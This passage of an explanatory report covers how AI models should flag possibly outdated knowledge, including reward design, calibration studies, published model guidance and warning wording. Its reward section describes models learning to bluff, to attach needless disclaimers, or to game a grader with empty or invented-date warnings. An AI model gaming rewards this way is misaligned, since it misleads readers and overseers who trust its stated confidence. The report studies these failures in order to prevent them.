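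Muse Glimmer was more responsive to a date in one particular place, a block in its standard prompt format that states its knowledge cutoff and today's date. Without that block, it named only the old province in 89% of its answers to one set of questions. It switched to the new map when the block gave a current date, and went back to the old map in 99% of answers when the block gave a date before the reform. It probably learned this from training examples that contained the same block. A developer could vary the date in such a block across training examples and reward the model for changing its warnings to match.

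### How a scoring rule teaches bluffing or constant disclaimers

Even with good data, the wrong reward would teach the wrong habit. Take two claims from the earlier estimates, each for a gap of 1.5 years. A medical recommendation has a 6% chance of having expired, and a remembered library version has a 78% chance. The model can state each one plainly or add a warning with the date and a place to check. Consider three scoring rules:

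- Under the accuracy rule, a plain claim earns 1 if it still holds and 0 if it has expired. A warning reduces the 1 to 0.8 for being wordy.
- Under the free-warning rule, a plain claim earns 1 if it holds and −1 if it has expired. A claim with a warning always earns 1.
- Under the priced-warning rule, plain claims earn the same as under the free-warning rule, but a claim with a warning always earns 0.8.

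These are the average rewards:

| Rule | Medical, plain | Medical, warning | Library, plain | Library, warning | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.18 | Never warn |
| Free warning | 0.88 | 1.00 | −0.56 | 1.00 | Always warn |
| Priced warning | 0.88 | 0.80 | −0.56 | 0.80 | Warn about the library only |

Under the accuracy rule, the model learns to bluff. It scores best by stating the library version plainly, although that version is probably unsafe. Under the free-warning rule, it learns to add disclaimers constantly, since even a claim with a one-in-a-million chance of having expired scores slightly higher with a warning. When warnings carry a penalty, a plain claim scores 1 − 2e on average, where e is the probability that the claim has expired. The model should therefore warn when e is above 10%, because a plain claim then scores less than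 the 0.8 it would get with a warning.

A developer can move the threshold by changing the penalty. If an outdated drug dose could seriously harm someone, the model might lose 9 points instead of 1 for stating an expired claim without a warning. The average reward for a plain claim would be 1 − 10e, and the model should warn whenever the expiry probability is above 2%. The recommendation with a 6% expiry probability would then get a warning too.

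The grader would also have to check what the warning says. If any warning earned 0.8, the model could earn that score by attaching "this may be out of date" to the library version with no date, or with an invented one. The reward should therefore depend on whether the warning identifies the right claim, gives a correct as-of date and names a source the reader can use.

Another option is to reward the model for stating a calibrated probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked models for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as:

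2pq − q²

The average score is highest when q, the model's stated confidence, equals p, the chance that its answer is right, so the model does best by being honest. Its average score is then p², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For the library version, which has a 22% chance of still being sound, stating 22% scores 0.05 on average and stating 95% scores −0.48.

They trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on questions about sets of paragraphs, some with the key paragraph missing. Its expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a version rewarded only for right answers. Accuracy was about the same, at 62% and 63% respectively. On six other tests, the calibration errors were 0.21 and 0.46. Calibration therefore carried over to new subjects better than abstention did in the study by Zhou and colleagues, though an error of 0.21 is still large.

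A probability also suits readers who need different levels of certainty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a system that answers only if the model's confidence reaches a target t. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and not answering scores 0. This score, averaged over every target from 0 to 1 and doubled, equals the reward Damani and colleagues used. One well-calibrated probability can therefore serve both a pharmacist who needs 99% certainty and a student who is happy with 70%.

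Both rewards depend on the age of the answer key. In the earlier example, 90% of a model's answers were correct at its cutoff and 81% were correct two years later. If the developer grades the model against answers from the cutoff, training will teach it to report 90% confidence, which is calibrated for the cutoff but too high two years later. To teach it to report 81%, the developer would have to put the later date in the prompt and grade the answers against what was true then.

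## When to warn the reader and what to say

A developer can't reward a model for good warnings until someone decides which claims need a warning and what it should say. OpenAI and Anthropic have published instructions for their models on this, but neither gives a threshold for when to warn.

### What developers ask for

The October 27, 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, lists outdated information as one of five causes of uncertainty (OpenAI, 2025). It says models should express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The less sure the model is, and the more harm a wrong answer could do, the more explicit it should be. The words "or should" cover cases such as a parent who would ignore a warning about an antibiotic but still needs to hear it.

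The document also ranks five outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A hedge therefore has a cost if the claim still holds and a benefit if it has expired. Call the cost a, the benefit b and the expiry probability e. Hedging is worthwhile on average when:

e × b > (1 − e) × a

For the medical recommendation with a 6% expiry probability, b has to be about 16 times a. The ranking shows which outcomes are better but not by how much, so the model has to judge that from what is at stake.

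In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer uses a web search and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 as of January 8, 2025. OpenAI rejects an answer that gives the population as "currently" 6,109,644, based on the 2022 census, because the model's knowledge is likely out of date. But the approved figure is 14% higher, and Paraguay can't have grown that much in about two years. Most of the difference must come from how the two sources arrive at their figures, so the example involves a disputed figure as well as an outdated one. It still shows the value of careful wording, because the rejected answer would have stayed true if it had said "The 2022 census counted 6,109,644 people" instead of using the word "currently."

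OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents an edition built around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new edition similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 rule of thumb is probably still a fair guide. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that models should also not tell people what they seem to want to hear. That matters when a user asks "It's still 60, isn't it?" about an age limit that may have changed.

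The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI usually writes the document to be up to three months ahead of its models' actual behavior. OpenAI measured overall compliance in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models. That average covers all the text-related parts of the document, so it doesn't show how well the models express uncertainty.

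Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, includes the current date and the end of the model's reliable knowledge, June 2026. Claude should answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone on the current date. For current events, it should give its latest information, say that this may be outdated and suggest a web search. On any other subject where its knowledge could be superseded, it should also say so and direct the person to web search.

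Following that instruction literally would put a warning on nearly every sentence of medical or legal advice. But the same prompt also includes instructions to keep caveats brief and to mention the cutoff only when relevant. Claude has to work out how to reconcile these instructions itself.

In a few places, Anthropic gives Claude the missing fact instead of asking it to warn the reader. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to recommend one eating disorder helpline instead of another because the other no longer exists. An out-of-date phone number could harm a person in distress, and a warning that the number might be old would not help them much. This approach works only for changes that Anthropic has noticed, and each one has to be added separately.

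The most complete example of a warning is in the Claude Opus 5 prompt of October 30, 2026. Anthropic had suspended access to two other Claude models in June because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1. The prompt includes these dates and states that this notice is Claude's only source on the events. Because things may have changed since, the prompt instructs Claude to search for newer information if it can and otherwise suggest Anthropic's website. A user who asks about the suspension would learn what happened, when the information dates from and where to check for updates. A patient asking about a 2021 guideline needs the same three things, but Anthropic can't write a notice for every guideline.

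Anthropic also wants Claude to do the checking itself. Willison (2026) points out in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the Opus 4.7 prompt introduced a preference for using tools over asking people to look things up. An unofficial copy of the next version's prompt, in Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, tells Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, such as "whether a law still applies". If the copy is accurate, Anthropic once asked for a search in exactly the cases where Claude would otherwise need to warn the reader. The published Fable 5.1 prompt has no such rule, but Anthropic may have put one elsewhere. Willison (2026) found in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the published text omits important parts of the full prompt,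 and Claude told him that these include its guidelines on web search.

In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat apps. Google's suggested instructions for developers who use Gemini 3 Flash include the current year and the model's knowledge cutoff, but they don't show what prompt Google uses in its own app.

### A rule for when to warn

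A model should warn when the expected harm from a stale claim is greater than the cost of checking it. Let e be the expiry probability, H the average harm of acting on the claim if it has expired, and C the cost of checking. A reader who gets no warning and acts on the claim loses e × H on average. A reader who heeds a warning spends C and avoids that loss, provided the check finds the change. So the model should warn when:

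e × H > C

If the check would find only a fraction d of changes, the left side becomes e × d × H. A warning that sends a patient to a page that is itself out of date may not be worth giving, because d is low.

The table applies the rule to a model with a gap of 1.5 years. The chances for the drug dose and the library version come from the earlier estimates, and the chance for the deadline is based on an assumed rate of one change every fifty years. The dollar amounts are illustrative.

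| Claim | Expiry probability | Harm if stale | Expected harm | Cost of checking | Warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose from a guideline | 6% | $5,000 | $300 | $5 | Yes |
| Deadline for filing an appeal | 3% | $10,000 | $300 | $20 | Yes |
| Library version for a public website | 78% | $500 | $390 | $2 | Yes |
| Same version in a script for one afternoon | 78% | $1 | $0.78 | $2 | No |
| Choice between two throat lozenges | 6% | $20 | $1.20 | $5 | No |

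A model that warned only about the claims most likely to be stale would get both examples wrong. It would warn the programmer that the library version in the one-afternoon script is probably out of date, which isn't worth the programmer's time. It would also omit the warning about the deadline, which has probably not changed, even though someone who missed it could lose the whole case. To apply the rule, the model also needs information it often lacks, such as whether the programmer's website is public. It may have to ask, or assume the more serious use.

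The harm figure should count only changes that hurt. If a legislature has lengthened the deadline, a person who relies on the old one files early and loses nothing. If half of all changes lengthen deadlines, the expected harm falls to $150, still well above $20. The model can also suggest filing this week, which is cheaper than checking. Similarly, a German tenant who isn't sure whether an email is enough can send a signed letter.

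A model with a search tool can check far more cheaply than the reader can, so it should usually search before considering a warning. If the search finds nothing, the advice is less likely to be out of date, but the reader may still need to be told something. For example, if the search would find 80% of changes, an empty result lowers the chance that the dose is out of date from 6% to about 1.3%, and the expected harm from $300 to about $63. That is still more than the $5 it costs a pharmacist to look at the current label, so the answer should give the date of the advice and what the model searched.

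### Readers stop heeding frequent warnings

When outdated information could cause serious harm, the rule leads to many warnings. Under these assumptions, the drug dose would need a warning even if the chance that it was out of date were 0.2%. A page with ten such recommendations would have ten warnings.

Hospital prescribing software similarly alerts doctors to possible drug problems. A 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many overrides were probably sensible, since an alert can be correct but irrelevant to the patient. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the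 same patient encounter.

That figure comes from American primary care, not from chatbots, and the researchers observed the clinicians rather than assigning them different numbers of reminders. But it can show how the rule has to change. Suppose that each extra warning in an answer cuts the chance that the reader heeds any of them by 30%, and that all the warnings are equally valuable:

| Warnings in the answer | Chance of heeding each, relative to a single warning | Total benefit, relative to a single warning |
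|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 70% | 1.40 |
| 3 | 49% | 1.47 |
| 5 | 24% | 1.20 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.40 |

When warnings are equally valuable, three do the most good, and ten do less than half as much as one. When they differ in value, a weak warning can do harm by drawing attention away from a strong one. Let S be the combined value of the warnings already in the answer, where each warning's value is its e × H minus C. Adding a warning worth V helps only if 0.7 × (S + V) > S, so V must be more than 43% of S. The drug dose warning is worth $295, so a second warning should be worth at least $126. A model can't calculate this precisely, but it can rank its possible warnings and keep the few that matter most.

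Grouping warnings reduces their number further. If the ten recommendations all come from the same guideline, one warning that names the guideline and its year covers them all, and the reader has only that guideline to check.

### Four ways to word a warning

A blanket disclaimer is a general notice that the model has a cutoff. A vague hedge adds doubt to a claim without giving a reason. A dated claim includes the time when it was true, and a specific warning adds what may have changed and where to check. The examples below are illustrations, not model output. They use answers from earlier sections and assume that the model's training text ended before each change.

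| Form | Patient with rectal cancer | Tenant in Germany | Python programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | "Watch-and-wait is not formally recommended. My information may be out of date." | "Your objection must be a signed letter. My information may be out of date." | "Use cryptography 41.0.3. My information may be out of date." |
| Vague hedge | "As far as I know, watch-and-wait is probably not recommended." | "I believe your objection has to be a signed letter." | "Version 41.0.3 should be fine." |
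| Dated claim | "In 2021, Spanish cancer specialists did not formally recommend watch-and-wait outside trials and selected cases." | "As of mid-2024, an objection had to be a signed letter." | "Version 41.0.3 was the latest release in August 2023." |
| Specific warning | The dated claim, plus: "New results may have changed this. Before you agree to surgery, ask your doctors what the latest guideline recommends." | The dated claim, plus: "The rule on emails may have changed. Check section 574b as it stood on the day you object, or send a signed letter to be safe." | The dated claim, plus: "Later advisories may affect it. Look it up in the OSV database and install the newest release with no known flaw." |

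The blanket disclaimer gives the patient no reason to check this claim in particular. The vague hedge does point to a claim, but the patient can't tell whether the doubt is about the model's recall of the advice or about whether the advice is still current. OpenAI's suggested phrase "If my information is up to date" is a little better because it gives the cause of the doubt, though it doesn't indicate how old the information is.

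Adding a date can make a false claim true. "Watch-and-wait is not formally recommended" has been wrong since 2025, but "Watch-and-wait was not formally recommended in 2021" is still right. The dated claim will also stay right if a patient copies it into an email and a relative reads it a year later without the disclaimer at the bottom of the chat. The date has to be correct, though, and models often fail to link advice to its year. If a model can estimate when it learned something but can't identify which edition it came from, "as of about 2021" is more honest than a precise year.

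A date adds only a few words, so a model can put one on every claim that is likely to change. It can then keep the longer, specific warning for the two or three claims with the highest expected harm. When a model is unsure about a large part of an answer, OpenAI suggests placing a qualifier either near the relevant part or at the end. For a claim that may be out of date, the warning is better placed beside the claim, since a patient who stops reading after the recommendation would miss a warning at the end.

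### How people respond to hedges and disclaimers

Most experiments on hedging test doubt about whether an answer is correct, rather than whether it is out of date. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine hedged in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

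The result suggests that warnings can work, because a few words changed what people did. But readers may pass over dated claims such as "As of 2021", which are impersonal, as they seem to have passed over the impersonal hedges. A first-person version, such as "The latest guideline I know of is from 2021", might work better, but it would need testing.

Disclaimers have had more mixed results. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic puzzles and visual estimates. They tested three ways of discouraging people from trusting it too much, including a disclaimer. All three reduced reliance on bad advice but generally did not make people better at judging when to follow the model. One would expect this of a blanket disclaimer, since it applies equally to good and bad advice.

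A long answer can weaken a warning. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people given models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy. A page of fluent detail on how surgeons carry out watch-and-wait could therefore outweigh one sentence about the guideline's age.

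Selective warnings can also make the claims without a warning seem more reliable. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people false news headlines, some with warnings. The unmarked headlines seemed more accurate than they did to people who saw no warnings, as if someone had checked them. A model that warns about two of ten recommendations may likewise make the other eight look current. Giving a date for all ten would reduce that impression, because the reader could see that the model had not checked the other eight.

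A direct experiment would show people the same outdated answer in the four forms in the table and let them use a browser. Researchers would record who checked it, who found the current advice, and how many people also checked a claim that hadn't changed. The last measure matters because wording that makes everyone check everything would be no better than a blanket disclaimer.

### Whether hedging words match confidence

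A well-worded warning helps only if the model gives it at the right time. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' hedges reflect how unsure they are. A faithful model would write "I'm certain" when it gives the same answer every time it is asked and "I think" when its answers vary. Models largely failed to do this. Ordinary prompts asking them to express uncertainty helped only slightly, and methods designed to match confidence to accuracy sometimes made the hedges less faithful. Prompts based on how people reflect on their own thinking improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

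The 2026 study of financial facts supports the same conclusion, since GPT-5 was right about most of the older facts it denied knowing. Readers can't learn what a hedge means if the model often hedges when it knows the answer.

Models have also become less likely to include medical disclaimers when answering health questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to under 1% for those from 2025. Most readers probably lost little, since these were general reminders that a chatbot is not a doctor. But the models evidently did not replace them with anything more specific to each claim.

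A model whose stated confidence perfectly matched its internal confidence would still write "I'm certain" beside an outdated claim it had memorized well, so the warning has to be based on how old the claim is and how quickly such facts change. Training a model to report its confidence more faithfully could even remove the few hedges that outdated claims now get by accident.

### The case against more hedging

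Critics of hedging have a good argument that caveats clutter answers. A reader who asks how to take a tablet wants to know how many and how often, and every caveat delays that answer. Anthropic evidently agrees, since it added instructions for short caveats to two prompts this year. Clutter is a good reason to cut blanket disclaimers, which take up space in every answer, but a weaker reason to leave out dates. "The 2021 guideline recommends" is hardly longer than "The current guideline recommends", and it is more accurate.

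Another concern is that people will lose trust in a model that is always unsure and go to a more confident source that may be worse. A patient could turn from a hesitant chatbot to a blog post that promises a cure. Kim and colleagues found that hedging lowered participants' confidence in the system but made the participants' own answers more accurate, so some of that confidence was misplaced. A model can also give the date of its information without expressing doubt. A librarian who hands over the 2021 edition and mentions that there may be a later one doesn't seem less competent. If the model adds warnings only to claims that need them, people should also find its unhedged answers more believable.

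The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. A developer that attaches "check with a professional" to everything can blame users for any mistake, even users who have no professional to ask. The Fable 5.1 prompt has Claude note that it isn't a lawyer or financial advisor when it answers legal or financial questions. The disclaimer is true, but it doesn't help a tenant who can't afford a lawyer find out whether section 574b has changed.

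A warning transfers responsibility fairly only if the reader can act on it. The developer should therefore have the model do any check it can do with little effort, and warn the reader only about what it could not settle. The warning should also leave the choice to the reader. According to the new Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, a model can raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but its role is to support the decision rather than treat its own prediction as the user's choice. The patient should hear that the guideline may have changed, before agreeing to surgery, and then decide with the doctors.

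### Professionals and lay readers

A surgeon and a patient who ask the same question about watch-and-wait need different warnings. The surgeon can find and read a new guideline in a few minutes, so even a small chance that the advice has changed justifies a warning. The harm from outdated advice may also be greater, because the surgeon can apply it to every patient who comes in. But the surgeon already sees alerts all day, and a long explanation of why guidelines change would waste time. A short warning is enough, such as "Spanish guideline, 2021 edition; check for a newer one, especially on non-operative management."

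The patient may not know that guidelines have editions, or how to tell whether a new study has changed the advice, so a link to a Spanish oncology journal would not work as a warning. A more useful warning gives the patient a question to ask: "Is watch-and-wait an option for me under the latest guideline?" The patient may also need to know what to do in the meantime. For a drug dose, that would normally mean taking the medicine as prescribed until a pharmacist has confirmed the dose, because stopping suddenly can be more dangerous than taking an outdated dose.

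Professionals can also misread a date. A lawyer who sees "as of October 2026" may think someone checked the law in October, when the date might only be the model's training cutoff. Lay readers could make the same mistake, but they are less likely to repeat the claim to a court. The answer should distinguish "I found this version in force on October 12" from "my training text ends in October".

The model usually doesn't know who is reading. OpenAI points out in its account of the Model Spec that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer. The model can use clues, such as a question phrased in drug codes or section numbers. When there are none, the safer default is wording a patient can act on, with the guideline's name and year for anyone who can look it up.

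### Agents that act without a reader

A coding agent may write a version number into a file that nobody reads, and another program may install that version a minute later, so there is no one to warn. OpenAI notes that some developers' software takes a model's output directly and requires an exact format. The 2025 Model Spec says the model should follow instructions without comment when a developer asks only to have text or code converted to a new form. In one example, the model is asked to add type annotations to a function that contains a possible bug, and the approved answer leaves the bug alone.

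Under the same approach, an agent asked by a developer to convert a list of libraries to a new format would leave cryptography 41.0.3 in place. Changing the version without permission could break the program, so leaving it may be right. But the agent should report the old version somewhere a person will see it, such as a log, a test result or the description of the proposed change. Newsroom America reports that the new edition of the Model Spec has more guidance on communicating side effects, though Mowshowitz reports that users can now override the principle.

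An agent can use the warning rule to decide when to check a version. Looking one up in a registry costs perhaps a cent, so checking is worthwhile even for the one-afternoon script, where the expected harm is 78 cents. An agent that can reach an advisory database therefore has almost no reason to rely on a remembered version. For the same reason, a program that blocks an outdated version, as YUL does, is better than one that adds a note to the file.

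If the agent can't complete the check, it has to decide whether to go on. It can build a test version of a website with a library it couldn't check, because the owner can replace the library later. It should not rely on a rule from memory to change a patient's dose in a hospital record, or to file a court document on the last day it believes the law allows. In those cases it should stop and ask a person, and if it has permission to file the court document, it should file early.

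Agents also pass results to each other, and a date in a sentence can get lost when the next agent summarises it. Separate fields for each claim would be safer. For the tenant, the fields might read "rule: signed letter; as of: June 2024; checked: no; check at: section 574b, German Civil Code". Software could then refuse to send an email objection until someone replaced "no" with a date. "Checked: no" also avoids the mistake model judges made with internet standards, when they took "no replacement recorded" as proof that a document was still in force.
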